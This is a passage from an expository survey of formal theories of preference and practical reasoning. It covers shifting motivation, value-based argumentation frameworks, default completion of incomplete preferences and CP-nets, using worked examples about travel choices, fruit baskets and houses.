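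Simplicity can also help, but it may not clearly favour one model. In the shifting model, either no properties or three motivate Coco, and he ranks four bundles, including the empty one. The fixed model is larger, with four properties and six ranked bundles, but it is more stable because the same properties always motivate him. Coco's own account would be more useful here. If he says he hadn't noticed the sizes until somebody brought in the pears, that favours the shifting model.

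### Predicting choices in new contexts

A ranking of particular options doesn't cover options the agent has never met. A ranking of bundles may cover them, because a new option can have familiar properties. Dietrich and List define three methods of prediction, each bolder than the one before:

| Method | When it makes a prediction | What guarantees that the prediction is right |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | The new menu offers exactly the same full bundles as a menu already observed | Some model of this kind fits all the agent's choices, including those not yet seen |
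| Semi-courageous | The observer has seen the same context properties before, and has seen a menu that the agent perceived in the same way | The observer's own model can be extended to fit the unseen choices |
| Courageous | As above, but only context properties that the model treats as affecting salience need to match | The model can be extended without any further context property affecting salience |

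Suppose an observer has seen Bonnie take the banana from basket B and now wants to predict her choice from basket A. The cautious method makes no prediction, because taking an apple from A is polite and taking the one in B was not. Politeness does not motivate Bonnie, so she perceives the two baskets in the same way, and the semi-courageous method correctly predicts that she will take the banana.

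The courageous method can make bad predictions about William. An observer who has watched him choose only from baskets without chocolate will assign him Pauline's model, in which nothing affects salience. The courageous method predicts that he will politely take a small fruit from basket C, but he takes the banana. The semi-courageous method makes no prediction, because the observer has never seen William near chocolate.

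Models that fit the same observations can also predict different choices. Ana's two trips fit a model in which she is motivated only by low emissions, and they also fit one in which she is motivated only by comfort. But if she must choose between a comfortable diesel train and a cramped plane that runs on clean fuel, the first model predicts that she will fly and the second that she will take the train. The semi-courageous method supports both predictions equally well, each based on a different model.

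Even the two models of Coco can lead to different results. Suppose the baskets without chocolate that the observer has seen him choose from contained only big and small fruit, and the next such basket contains medium and small fruit. In the shifting model, Coco sees no difference between fruits when there is no chocolate, so the observer can predict that he will accept either. In the fixed model, "medium" and "small" are different bundles that he has never compared without chocolate, so none of the three methods gives an answer.

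Dietrich and List conclude that an observer should want a psychologically accurate model even if prediction is the only goal. A model that fits past choices by coincidence will probably fail when circumstances change. The observer cannot identify the accurate model from their guarantees, though. The guarantees give conditions that the agent's unseen choices must meet for a prediction to be right, and two train trips are very little evidence that the choices meet them. A large and varied sample of contexts would make it more reasonable to assume that they do.

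### Is this multi-attribute utility theory?

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks that much of this is familiar. Schwarz, in *Dietrich and List on reasons*, describes the theory as a version of multi-attribute utility theory with some added flexibility. Multi-attribute utility theory is a standard tool for analysing decisions, and Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa wrote a well-known book on it. It represents each option as a list of attributes and gives a utility to each list. In the simplest form, the utility of option $x$ is a weighted sum of its scores on the $n$ attributes:

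$$U(x) = w_1 u_1(x) + w_2 u_2(x) + \dots + w_n u_n(x).$$

The utility function that scored Ana's journeys by their time and emissions was of this type.

Schwarz likes multi-attribute utility theory, so he does not mean the comparison as a criticism. He regards the idea that the relevant properties can change with the context as new, but he is not convinced that it is needed. Pauline's choices depend on the menu, but explaining them does not require this idea, because the same properties always motivate her.

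Framing effects are a better case for shifting motivation. Shoppers may react differently to "80% fat-free" and "20% fat", although both descriptions fit the same yoghurts. Dietrich and List therefore allow being 80% fat-free and being 20% fat to count as different properties, either of which may motivate a shopper. Schwarz objects that if properties are distinguished this finely, an outcome may no longer determine which ones it has.

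The problem is clearest when two identical yoghurts carry different labels. If both descriptions are true of both yoghurts, the shopper should be indifferent, but she may well choose the one labelled "fat-free". The modeller could add "has a fat-free label" to the list of properties, but a label is an ordinary attribute, so the modeller would no longer need shifting motivation to explain the choice.

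Dietrich and List have already conceded part of this, since their equivalence result shows that shifting motivation is never needed just to fit choices. The case for it has to rest on psychology and prediction. They describe a man fighting an alcohol addiction who stays out of a bar because he predicts the wine would tempt him. If his preferences over whole evenings were fixed, he could go in, enjoy the company and not drink. He stays out because he expects to care about different things in the bar. A fixed ranking with "in a bar" among its properties could reproduce his choices, but it would not represent the change he fears. This is a good reason to keep the shifting model for cases like his, though it doesn't show that most framing effects work the same way.

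### What makes a property motivating

Schwarz also asks what it means for a context to "select" a property, his term for making it motivationally salient. Suppose you prefer coffee to peppermint tea because of the taste, and the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones. A model in which only the cup's colour motivates you predicts your choice correctly, even though you don't care about the colour.

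He suggests that Dietrich and List could define a selected property as one that is a reason for the agent's preference. But then they could not explain reasons as selected properties, because the definition would be circular. The definition would also leave unclear why selection is related to attention, which is supposed to explain why motivation shifts.

One possible reply is to swap the cups. If you still take the coffee when it comes in a blue cup, the colour made no difference. This is the test for motivating properties, and it works when the observer can vary taste and colour separately. If coffee always comes in red cups and tea in blue, the test will count both properties as motivating, as it did for the voter. Even when the test works, it gives evidence that a property motivates you but doesn't explain what motivation is.

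Dietrich and List deliberately leave that open. They treat salience as a basic notion that psychologists could explain by attention, awareness, emotional response or something else, and they show that the theory can be tested without such an explanation. For example, if at most three properties can motivate an agent at once, she can perceive at most $2^3 = 8$ different bundles, so her preferences in any one state of mind can have at most eight levels. If she reliably distinguished nine, the hypothesis would be false.

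This is enough for a theory that predicts choices, since sciences often use a term before anyone can define it. But it does not answer Schwarz if the theory is also meant to explain what reasons are.

### Reasons that are not properties of what you want

His remaining criticism is that the theory leaves out some reasons. Suppose your reason for carrying an umbrella is that it is raining. It will be raining whether or not you carry the umbrella, and you don't particularly like rain. If we describe the two outcomes fully, you prefer carrying the umbrella because you stay dry and warm, even though your arm is a little uncomfortable.

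Schwarz concludes that "reason" covers two things. Some reasons are features of outcomes that matter to you in themselves, such as being warm. Others are facts, such as the rain, which suggest that an action will bring about what matters. In his view, Dietrich and List model only the features that matter in themselves. Itai Sher has tried to model the facts that favour an action.

Rain affects whether you take an umbrella by changing what the options do, while your motivation stays the same. Carrying nothing keeps you dry on a fine day but not in the rain, so it is better to treat "keeps me dry" as a relational property, which an option can have in one context and lack in another. A defender of the theory might instead treat rain as a context property that makes staying dry salient. This also predicts that you take the umbrella, but it wrongly implies that you care about staying dry only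 when it rains. You care about it in fine weather too, and would mind if someone sprayed you with a hose.

This reply works only if you know what the weather is. If you carry an umbrella on a dry day because you believed a bad forecast, you would have stayed dry without it. A modeller who left out beliefs would have to explain your choice by something else you like about umbrellas. The modeller therefore needs to add probabilities, so that you compare what you expect from each option. Dietrich and List extend their theory to choices under uncertainty, which makes room for such beliefs. The rain then counts as a reason because it changes what you expect an umbrella to do for you.

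An observer who asks people for their reasons needs to distinguish the properties that motivate them from their beliefs about their options. If Ana says she took the train because it is cleaner, she has named a property that motivates her, but if she says she took it because the airline had cancelled her flight, she has reported a belief about her options. An observer who added "taken when the flight is cancelled" to the list of things she likes about trains would have misunderstood her.

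## Arguing from values to a preferred action

When Ana explains why she took the train, she may mention what she cares about, what she believes about her options, or both. Atkinson and Bench-Capon keep these apart with their five-part scheme for arguments about action. One argument for the train fills the five places like this:

| Part of the scheme | Ana's argument |
|---|---|
| Circumstances R | She is at home and has a meeting in the city |
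| Action A | Take the train |
| New circumstances S | She is in the city, after a journey that emitted 10 kg of carbon dioxide |
| Goal G | To reach the meeting without emitting much |
| Value V | Low emissions |

Separating states, goals and values helps an observer predict what someone will do when her first choice is unavailable. In an example from Atkinson and Bench-Capon's *States, Goals and Values*, someone walks into a bar on a hot day and asks for a pint of lager, which will quench her thirst and make her happier. If the lager has run out, a barman who knows only her order can't suggest anything else, but one who knows she is thirsty can offer water.

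Older accounts of practical reasoning left out the value behind the goal. The philosopher Anthony Kenny described a man who has to be in London at 4.15 and so decides to catch the 2.30 train. This reasoning leaves out why he wants to be in London, so it gives no basis for comparing the trip with a day at home.

### Mapping the possible actions

To generate such arguments systematically, Atkinson and Bench-Capon build an action-based alternating transition system. It contains a set of states, a set of agents, and the actions open to each agent. A transition function gives the next state for each joint action (one action by each agent). They label each transition + if it promotes a given value, − if it demotes the value, and = if it does neither.

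In Ana's case the airline is a second agent. If she goes to the airport and the airline runs the flight, she reaches the city early, so the transition gets a + for saving time. If she goes and the airline cancels, she is stuck at the airport, so the transition gets a −. Each + gives Ana an argument for doing her part in that joint action, and each − an argument against it. The labels go on transitions because whether a state is an improvement depends on where the agent started. For example, having €100 promotes wealth only for someone who had less before.

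Atkinson and Bench-Capon use the method to solve the old puzzle of a farmer who must ferry a dog, a chicken and a bag of seeds across a river, one at a time, without letting the dog eat the chicken or the chicken eat the seeds. The farmer cares most about keeping his possessions, then about making progress, and least about the dog's company. At one point he could safely row either the dog or the seeds across, and either would be progress, so he takes the dog for its company. An observer can therefore learn about a minor value from a choice in which the more important values are tied.

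### Objections about facts and about values

Seventeen critical questions go with the scheme, and each can produce an objection. Atkinson and Bench-Capon sort them into three groups: problem formulation, which concerns how to draw the transition system; epistemic questions, about the current state and what other agents will do; and choice, about alternatives and side effects. Here are some of them applied to Ana's argument:

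| Critical question | Possible objection | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Are the circumstances as described? | The meeting is online | Epistemic |
| Will the other agents do their part? | The drivers are on strike | Epistemic |
| Does the action have the stated consequences? | The train arrives after the meeting ends | Problem formulation |
| Is the value a legitimate one? | One passenger's emissions aren't worth considering | Problem formulation |
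| Is there another way to promote the value? | A video call would emit even less | Choice |
| Does the action demote another value? | The train takes two hours longer than the plane | Choice |

Ana can answer a factual objection, such as the strike, only with facts. But she can agree that the train is two hours slower and still take it, because low emissions matter more to her than saving two hours. Only her response to the longer trip is evidence of how she ranks her values.

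Atkinson and Bench-Capon's model of a British debate about speed cameras shows how a choice depends on both facts and values. Suppose the government ranks its budget first, then life, freedom and compliance with the law, and expects cameras to slow drivers down and so reduce deaths. It should install cameras to save lives. Training drivers would also save lives, but it costs too much. If the government expects drivers to keep speeding, it should still install cameras, but to help its budget. If it keeps its original expectations but ranks freedom above life, it should do nothing. An observer who sees the cameras go up and knows how the government ranks its values still cannot tell whether it expects to save lives.

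Bench-Capon and Atkinson describe a website, Parmenides, that uses critical questions to find out why people oppose a policy. It asks visitors separately about the circumstances, the action, its consequences and the values behind it. Officials can then see whether people dispute the government's facts or its priorities, which they could not learn from a petition.

### Which arguments survive

Once an agent has several arguments that conflict, she needs a way to decide which to accept. In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung showed how to do this using only a set of arguments and a record of which ones attack which. His main definitions are:

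- A set of arguments is conflict-free if no argument in it attacks another.
- A set defends an argument if it attacks everything that attacks that argument.
- A set is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.
- A preferred extension is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains.

Trevor's argument for flying to Paris and Katie's for taking the train attack each other. Each forms a preferred extension on its own, and Dung's theory gives no reason to choose between them. It also rejects any plan with an unanswered drawback. Suppose Ana considers four arguments:

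- T: take the train, because it emits less than the plane.
- D: don't take the train, because it takes two hours longer.
- X: take a taxi to the meeting on arrival, because it is faster than the bus.
- N: don't take the taxi, because the bus emits less.

D attacks T and N attacks X. Nothing attacks D or N, so only those two survive. Ana therefore has reasons against the train and the taxi but no reason in favour of any option.

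Bench-Capon, in *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, added values to the theory in 2002. A value-based argumentation framework consists of arguments, attacks, a set of values and a function $\mathrm{val}$ that assigns one value to each argument. An audience is a ranking of the values, and may represent a single person. Argument $x$ defeats argument $y$ for an audience if

$$x \text{ attacks } y \quad\text{and not}\quad \mathrm{val}(y) > \mathrm{val}(x).$$

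An attack therefore fails if the audience prefers the attacked argument's value to the attacking argument's. It succeeds if the two arguments have the same value or the audience has not ranked their values. Dung's other definitions carry over with "defeats" in place of "attacks". Factual arguments get the value "truth", which every audience must rank first. Otherwise Ana could dismiss the argument about the strike by ranking the climate above truth.

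Here are the results for Ana's four arguments under two value orderings:

| Argument | Value | Low emissions first | Saving time first |
|---|---|---|---|
| T: take the train | Low emissions | Accepted | Defeated by D |
| D: the train is slower | Saving time | Accepted | Accepted |
| X: take the taxi | Saving time | Defeated by N | Accepted |
| N: the bus emits less | Low emissions | Accepted | Accepted |

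Ana takes the train and then the bus if she ranks low emissions first, but the taxi rather than the train if she ranks saving time first. Under the first ordering she accepts both T and D, which means she takes the train even though it is slower.

### When there is exactly one answer

Bench-Capon, Doutre and Dunne (2007) state in *Audiences in argumentation frameworks* that an audience has exactly one preferred extension, which is non-empty, if the audience ranks all the values and there is no cycle of attacks among arguments that all have the same value. *Algorithms and Complexity Results for Persuasive Argumentation* (2011) includes the condition on cycles in its definition of a framework.

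The proof relies on the fact that any cycle of attacks must contain at least two values. At some point in the cycle, an argument with a lower-ranked value therefore attacks one with a higher-ranked value. That attack fails, so deleting all the failed attacks leaves no cycles. We can then accept every argument that nothing attacks, reject the arguments those attack, and repeat with the rest until we have accepted or rejected every argument.

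Trevor's trip to Paris breaks the second condition. He and Katie find it boring to travel alone, which gives one argument for taking the train together and another for flying together. These arguments attack each other, and both promote the value of avoiding boredom. If Trevor ranks that value first, he has two preferred extensions, one in which they take the train and one in which they fly. Bench-Capon and Atkinson suggest that he could choose the plane because it also saves time, which he ranks second.

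When the ranking of values is complete, a computer can find the accepted arguments quickly. An unknown ranking is much harder to work with because the number of possible rankings grows quickly, reaching about 3.6 million for ten values. Bench-Capon and colleagues prove that deciding whether a given argument is accepted under at least one ranking is NP-complete, so a computer can check a proposed ranking quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Deciding whether the argument is accepted under every ranking is coNP-complete, which is equally hard because it amounts to searching for a ranking under which the argument is rejected.

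The problem becomes easy if the observer knows every argument the agent accepts. Bench-Capon and colleagues give a fast algorithm that takes a set of arguments and looks for a ranking of values under which the agent accepts exactly that set. If the observer knows only one argument the agent accepts, a computer may have to search through combinations of the others she might accept with it. When there are only a few values, as in Ana's case, it can try every ranking.

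### Starting from the arguments someone keeps

These calculations start from a value ordering, but Searle argued that people usually form their preferences by deliberating. In *Explaining preferences with argument positions*, Doutre, Bench-Capon and Dunne (2005) therefore start from the arguments a person wants to keep and look for the value orderings that make those arguments defensible.

Their example is a politician drafting a manifesto. She wants to include the arguments for her main policies and exclude any argument for raising taxes. All other arguments are optional. A position contains all the arguments she wants, plus any optional ones that help to defend them. The whole set must be admissible under some ranking of values, which the procedure produces as an output.

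Bench-Capon and colleagues construct a position as a dialogue between a proponent and an opponent:

1. The proponent puts forward the desired arguments. If one of them attacks another, the proponent ranks the value of the attacked argument higher, so that the attack fails.
2. The opponent names an argument that defeats one of the proponent's and that none of the proponent's arguments defeats.
3. The proponent replies in the way that commits them to least. If possible, they add an optional argument that defeats the attacker without any new ranking. Otherwise they rank the value of the attacked argument above the attacker's. If that fails too, they add an optional argument that needs new rankings to work.
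4. The second and third steps repeat until one side cannot move. If the opponent is stuck, the proponent has a position and a ranking that supports it. If the proponent is stuck, no position exists.

An observer can apply this to Ana by assuming that T is her argument for taking the train. The opponent raises D, the two extra hours. No argument in the framework attacks D, so the proponent has to rank low emissions above saving time, and the observer infers that Ana does too. This inference depends on the assumption that T is her argument, and she may take the train for comfort instead.

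The dialogue can also produce a ranking that the person doesn't need. Modgil and Bench-Capon discuss an argument A that concerns life and two arguments, B and C, that concern property. A attacks B, B attacks C, and C attacks A. If life ranks first, C's attack on A fails. If property ranks first, A's attack on B fails, so B defeats C and A survives again. A is therefore acceptable under either ranking. But a proponent who starts from A cannot use B to answer C, because A attacks B, so the proponent has to rank life above property.

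Modgil and Bench-Capon solve this by treating value preferences as arguments too. If the proponent says that life matters more than property, the opponent has to reply that property matters more. The proponent can then withdraw the first claim and use B against C, since the opponent is now committed to the ranking under which B survives. An observer can check more simply by reversing each inferred preference and seeing whether the person's arguments still stand. Ana's argument for the train does not stand when her preference is reversed, so if the framework is right, she needs to rank low emissions above saving time.

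The observer also has to assume a rule for how a preference affects an attack. Zaninotto, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *On the Existence of an Inverse Solution for Preference-Based Reductions in Argumentation*, study four such rules in frameworks where people rank arguments instead of values. For all four, a computer can quickly determine whether any ranking explains which arguments a person accepts, rejects and leaves undecided. But the rules give different answers. Suppose Ana accepts T and rejects D, insisting that the extra two hours are no reason against the train. Under a rule that cancels D's attack, no ranking explains this, because D would still be accepted. Under a rule that reverses the attack, T defeats D, so a preference for T explains why she accepts T and rejects D. Zaninotto and colleagues suggest studying which rules people use.

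In value-based frameworks, preferences cancel attacks, so Ana's rejection of D is a useful clue. Preferring low emissions would let her take the train despite the delay, but it would not make the delay irrelevant. If she says the delay is irrelevant, she probably has another argument that the observer has missed.

### When a new argument reverses the ranking

Suppose the observer now sees Ana take a taxi from the station when she could have taken the bus, and assumes that X is her argument for doing so. She must rank low emissions above saving time to keep T, but the reverse to keep X. No ranking allows both, so the dialogue ends without a position.

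Then the observer learns that Ana works on the train, which gives a new argument:

- W: the train costs Ana no time, because she can work on it.

W attacks D, and both have the value of saving time, so the attack succeeds under every ranking. T can now be defended without any ranking. X still requires one, and the dialogue now leads to a ranking of saving time above low emissions, the reverse of the original conclusion. The same two train trips therefore no longer show that Ana puts the climate before her time. The observer can test the new ranking on a day when she has no work to do. W then fails, so if saving time matters more to her, she should not take the train.

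Ana's choices of the train over the plane and the taxi over the bus can also be explained by the amount of carbon dioxide at stake. The train saves about 140 kg compared with the plane, while the bus might save one or two kg compared with the taxi. Ana could sensibly give up time for the larger saving but not the smaller. A simple ranking of values can't represent this because it doesn't include amounts. Modgil and Bench-Capon propose extending the theory to arguments that promote a value to different degrees.

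Ana may also rank her values differently from one occasion to the next. *Disagree and Commit* (2025) notes that different value orderings can represent perspectives within one agent as well as different agents. It also studies how much adding arguments can change the agreement between orderings, and gives conditions that limit the change.

Two court cases that Atkinson and Bench-Capon discuss show how easily an observer could overlook an argument. In Young v Hitchens (1844), Young had almost closed his net around some fish when a rival fisherman came in through the gap and caught them. The English court found for the rival, because Young had never possessed the fish and it was not the court's job to decide what counted as unfair competition. In Ghen v Rich (1881), Ghen harpooned a whale that later washed ashore, where another man found and sold it. Ghen had not possessed the whale either,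 but the Massachusetts court found for him.

In Atkinson and Bench-Capon's model, a single ranking of values can explain both decisions, so an observer can't conclude from the decisions alone that the second court cared more about protecting people's livelihoods. The second case involved an extra argument, that by an established whaling convention, the whale belonged to the man who had harpooned it. Respect for that convention was a reason to find for Ghen, even for a court that did not want to make new law about competition.

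### Who chooses the values?

One objection is that the observer partly determines the result by deciding which values there are and which arguments promote them. For instance, if the observer gave W the value "getting work done" instead of "saving time", the proponent would have to rank work above saving time for W to defeat D, so the same behaviour would reveal an extra preference. Even the claim that the train promotes low emissions depends on comparing it with the plane, since the train demotes them compared with a video call.

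More than one value can also explain a real decision. In Keeble v Hickergill (1707), an English court found for a man who lured ducks to his rented pond to sell, after a neighbour maliciously scared them away with guns. Some researchers think the court was protecting a valuable trade, and others think it was protecting a man's rights on his own land. Someone inferring the court's preferences would get a different value from each reading, and so a different ranking.

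One reply is that identifying the values is part of formulating the problem, and that anyone can use the critical questions to challenge the analyst's choices. Bench-Capon and colleagues add that the relevant values come from the arguments people make, as in American debating competitions where each side has to state the value it is defending. This works if Ana has explained herself, but an observer who has seen only her trips has to find the values elsewhere. Researchers have borrowed general lists, such as Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values and Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, but Atkinson and Bench-Capon report that these often fit a particular problem poorly.

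In *States, Goals and Values*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon admit that their earlier transition systems gave no justification for the value labels. They now derive each label from an explicit rule that compares the states before and after an action. For Ana, a journey could count as promoting low emissions if it gets her to the city and emits less than 50 kg. The state she reaches must then include the journey's emissions. Agents can have different lists of values and can reject each other's rules. Someone who thinks the limit should be 5 kg can dispute the limit itself instead of an unexplained plus sign. This makes the disagreement much clearer, but it doesn't show which rule Ana uses.

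The best protection against arbitrary labels is to use the same few values for many arguments. If T, D, X and N each had a separate value, Ana could rank T's above D's and X's above N's. The taxi would then not have conflicted with the train, and the observer would have had no reason to look for W. With shared values, what the observer infers from one choice restricts how they can explain the next. Kaci and van der Torre (2007), in *Preference-based Argumentation: Arguments Supporting Multiple Values*, let one argument promote several values instead of only one, as Ana's train may be both clean and comfortable. They use default rules to work out the most likely preferences between arguments.

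## Filling gaps in preferences by default

Suppose an observer knows that Ana cares most about emissions and next about comfort, but not whether the coach is comfortable. Or suppose the observer knows all about the coach, but not how much comfort matters to Ana. People fill such gaps with defaults, which are assumptions they make until they learn otherwise. A default can supply a missing fact about an option or a missing comparison between values. If the observer learns that a default was wrong, they may have to withdraw a conclusion about Ana's preferences that had seemed settled.

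### Options compared level by level

Visser, Hindriks and Jonker, in *Argumentation-Based Qualitative Preference Modelling with Incomplete and Uncertain Information*, describe options by attributes that each option either has or lacks, and assume that having an attribute is always better. The agent sorts the attributes into levels of importance and prefers the option that has more attributes on the highest level. If two options tie, the agent compares them on the next level down. This is called a lexicographic ordering because dictionaries order words by their first letter, then their second, and so on.

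In their example, Paul is choosing between three homes:

| Level | Attributes that matter | Villa | Apartment | Cottage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | Large, garden, close to work | Large, garden | Large, close to work | Garden |
| Middle | Near shops, quiet | None | Near shops | Near shops, quiet |
| Lowest | Detached | Detached | None | Detached |

The cottage has the most attributes in total but comes last because it has only one of the most important ones. The apartment beats the villa on the middle level.

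Visser and colleagues express this reasoning as arguments of the kind Dung studied. One argument is that Paul prefers the villa to the apartment because the villa is detached. Another undercuts it, because the apartment does better on a more important level. They prove that when the information is complete, the undefeated arguments give exactly the lexicographic ranking. They chose this ordering partly because Bonnefon and Fargier found in an experiment that, of several simple rules, rules of this type best predicted people's choices.

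### When an attribute is unknown

If the observer doesn't know whether a home has some attribute, there are several obvious things to do, and each can go wrong:

| Treatment of unknown attributes | What the observer doesn't know | Mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Assume the home has them | Whether the villa has a garden or is close to work | Ranks the villa above the apartment |
| Assume the home lacks them | Whether the villa has a garden or is close to work | Ranks the cottage above the villa |
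| Leave them out of the comparison | Whether the cottage is large | Ranks the cottage first |
| Conclude nothing | Whether the apartment is near shops | Misses that the apartment beats the cottage |

Leaving attributes out can even produce a cycle, because the observer may end up comparing each pair of homes on a different attribute.

Visser and colleagues want a strategy that is both safe and decisive. It is safe if the observer never infers a preference that the missing facts could overturn, and decisive if the observer infers every preference that the missing facts could not affect. The first three treatments are unsafe, and the last is safe but indecisive.

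One solution is to compare extreme cases. A completion of an option specifies whether it has each of its unknown attributes, so an option with $n$ unknown attributes has $2^n$ completions. Because an extra attribute never makes an option worse, the observer only needs to consider the best completion, which has all $n$ attributes, and the worst, which has none of them. If the worst completion of one option beats the best completion of another, the observer can infer a strict preference for the first.

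Suppose the observer doesn't know whether the apartment is near shops. The apartment beats the cottage on the highest level either way. But it beats the villa only if it is near shops, which would make it win on the middle level. Otherwise the two tie on that level and the villa wins because it is detached. The observer should therefore leave the apartment and the villa unranked relative to each other.

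Sometimes the extremes support only a weak preference. Suppose only a garden and quiet matter, and they matter equally. One house has a garden and may be quiet, while another is quiet but has no garden. The first house is at least as good whether or not it is quiet, so Paul can safely choose it.

The method can fail to rank two options that share an unknown attribute. Suppose two flats in the same building differ only in that one has a balcony, and quiet matters more than a balcony. If the observer doesn't know whether the building is quiet, the worst case for the flat with the balcony is a noisy building, and the best case for the other flat is a quiet one. The method therefore leaves the flats unranked, even though the one with the balcony is better whether the building is quiet or noisy.

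### Missing facts from background knowledge

An observer can often work out a missing fact from general knowledge. In *An Argumentation Framework for Qualitative Multi-Criteria Preferences*, Visser, Hindriks and Jonker add such knowledge to what they call a qualitative preference system, which has three kinds of criteria. A simple criterion ranks the values of one variable, such as sunny above not sunny. A cardinality criterion counts how many equally important criteria favour each option. A lexicographic criterion combines others in order of priority.

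In their example, a traveller wants above all to go somewhere new. After that, she cares equally about sunshine and about whether she or her companion speaks the local language. She can go to Barcelona or Rome, with either Juan, who speaks Spanish, or Mario, who speaks Italian. The observer knows she has been to Barcelona and fills in the rest with background rules: Mediterranean places are sunny unless there is evidence otherwise, she has visited only the places the observer has a record of, and nobody speaks a language unless the observer can show that they do.

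The observer can now rank all four holidays. Rome with Mario comes first, followed in order by Rome with Juan, Barcelona with Juan and Barcelona with Mario. But suppose the observer learns that she has been to Rome as well. Neither city is new, so the lower criteria decide. Rome with Mario and Barcelona with Juan now tie for first place. Barcelona with Juan also beats Rome with Juan, which reverses the earlier conclusion even though her priorities are the same and the observer has only learned a new fact about her past.

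These defaults fill in facts about the options, but the observer still has to know the traveller's criteria. Visser and colleagues leave default inference of other people's criteria and priorities to future work.

### Presumed facts and risk

A presumed attribute is worth less than a certain one because the presumption may be false, and how much less depends on the agent's attitude to risk. *An Argumentation Framework for Deriving Qualitative Risk Sensitive Preferences* (Visser, Hindriks and Jonker) illustrates this with two options. The first certainly has three of four equally important attributes and certainly lacks the fourth. The second presumably has all four, and each presumption has a 75% chance of being right, so it also has three attributes on average. If the presumptions are independent, it has all four attributes 32% of the time, three 42% and fewer than three 26%. A risk-averse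 agent takes the first option and a risk-prone agent takes the second.

If an attribute known for certain counts as 1, a risk-neutral agent who believes these presumptions are right 75% of the time counts each presumed attribute as 0.75. An agent who counts them as 0.6 may dislike risk, or may believe that the presumptions are right only 60% of the time. An observer who sees only the agent's choice cannot tell which explanation is correct.

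A very cautious agent might count certain attributes first and use presumed ones only to break ties. On this rule, no number of presumed attributes can outweigh a single certain one of equal importance. A risk-neutral agent adds up probabilities instead. Suppose house A certainly has two attributes and presumably lacks a third, while house B presumably has all three:

| Chance that a presumption is right | Expected attributes of A | Expected attributes of B | Preferred |
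|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.3 | 2.1 | A |
| 75% | 2.25 | 2.25 | Neither |
| 80% | 2.2 | 2.4 | B |

A small error in the probability can therefore reverse the inferred preference. Using a range of probabilities is safer. If the observer knows only that the chance is between 50% and 100%, A's expected total is between 2 and 2.5 attributes and B's is between 1.5 and 3. These ranges overlap, so the pair stays unranked. If the chance is between 80% and 90%, A's expected total is at most 2.2 and B's is at least 2.4, so the observer can infer a preference for B.

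Visser and colleagues also consider giving an unknown attribute a probability of 50%. In Paul's case, the expected number of attributes on the middle level would then be 0.5 for the apartment and 0 for the villa, so the apartment would win. It would win even with a 1% chance of being near shops, because any difference on the middle level overrides the certainty that the villa is detached. Using probabilities within each level therefore doesn't make the trade-offs between levels more reasonable.

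### Completing a ranking by default

Kaci and van der Torre consider gaps in the ranking itself. They start with a few statements that one value matters more than another, and use default reasoning to rank every argument, including arguments whose values the statements don't mention. They read "value $v$ matters more than value $w$" as requiring at least one argument that promotes $v$ to rank above every argument that promotes $w$. Their algorithm then gives each argument the highest rank that the statements allow:

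1. Take every argument that promotes no value on the losing side of a statement, and put these arguments on the top level.
2. Cross out each statement whose winning value is promoted by an argument just placed.
3. Repeat with the remaining arguments and statements to fill the next level, until every argument has a place.

Suppose an observer knows that Ana cares more about low emissions than about saving money, and more about saving money than about saving time. There is one argument for each of four journeys. The train promotes low emissions, the coach saves money and the plane saves time. The observer doesn't know what a lift from a colleague would promote.

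The train and the lift go on the top level because the coach and the plane each promote a value on the losing side of a statement. The observer then crosses out the statement that low emissions beat saving money, because the train satisfies it. Only saving time is now on a losing side, so the coach comes next and the plane last. The derived ranking therefore places the lift equal to the train and above the coach.

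Then the observer learns that the lift saves time. The lift can no longer go on the top level and ends up at the bottom with the plane, so the derived preference for the lift over the coach reverses.

This is an odd result, because the lift has fallen after the observer learned something good about it. Kaci and van der Torre call this way of completing a ranking optimistic, and also give a pessimistic version that puts each argument as low as possible. There, a statement requires every argument for the more important value to rank above at least one argument for the less important value. The two versions respond very differently to news about the lift:

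| What the observer knows about the lift | Optimistic ranking | Pessimistic ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Train and lift, coach, plane | Train, coach, plane and lift |
| It saves time | Train, coach, plane and lift | Train, coach, plane and lift |
| It saves time and has low emissions | Train, coach, plane and lift | Train and lift, coach, plane |

In the optimistic version, low emissions don't raise the rank of a lift that also saves time. The pessimistic ranking looks better here, because the lift moves up when the observer learns that it promotes Ana's most important value. Kaci and van der Torre describe their approach as deriving the most likely ordering, but it uses no probabilities, and we can't tell from the statements about Ana which version is more likely to be right.

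The statements can also conflict unexpectedly when options promote several values. Suppose Ana ranks low emissions above comfort and comfort above speed. The train is clean and comfortable, an electric car is clean and fast, and the plane is comfortable and fast. Most people would put the train first, since it promotes her two most important values. But on the optimistic reading, low emissions rank above comfort only if the car ranks above both the train and the plane, and comfort ranks above speed only if the train or the plane ranks above the car. No ranking satisfies both conditions, so the algorithm gives all three options the same rank. The observer would be wrong to conclude from this default answer that Ana is indifferent.

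### Other things being equal

A more cautious approach is to compare only options that are otherwise alike. When the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson told his wife that a round table was better than a square one, he meant one of similar height, wood and price, not that any round table was better than any square one. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011) builds a method on statements of this kind.

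If Ana prefers low emissions and short journeys, other things being equal, these preferences leave the slow, clean train and the fast, dirty plane unranked, just as her separate utility functions for time and emissions did.

A conditional preference network, or CP-net, also represents preferences that depend on other features. It is a diagram in which an arrow runs from one feature to another if the first affects what the agent prefers for the second. Each feature comes with a table of preferences. In an example from Boutilier and colleagues, a diner chooses a main course, a soup and a wine:

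| Feature | Depends on | Preference, other things being equal |
|---|---|---|
| Main course | Nothing | Meat over fish |
| Soup | Main course | Fish soup with meat, vegetable soup with fish |
| Wine | Soup | White with fish soup, red with vegetable soup |

To show that one dinner beats another, change one feature at a time, each time to something the diner likes better. For example, meat with vegetable soup and red wine beats fish with vegetable soup and red wine, because only the main course differs. Chains of such changes rank the eight dinners almost completely:

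1. Meat, fish soup, white wine
2. Meat, fish soup, red wine
3. Meat, vegetable soup, red wine
4. Unranked against each other: meat, vegetable soup, white wine; and fish, vegetable soup, red wine
5. Fish, vegetable soup, white wine
6. Fish, fish soup, white wine
7. Fish, fish soup, red wine

No chain of improvements connects the two dinners in fourth place. One has the preferred main course but the wrong soup for it and the wrong wine for the soup, while the other has the less preferred main course with the right soup and wine. The diner could prefer either dinner without contradicting any of the statements. The two are unranked because the network contains too little information to decide between them, even if the diner does have a preference.

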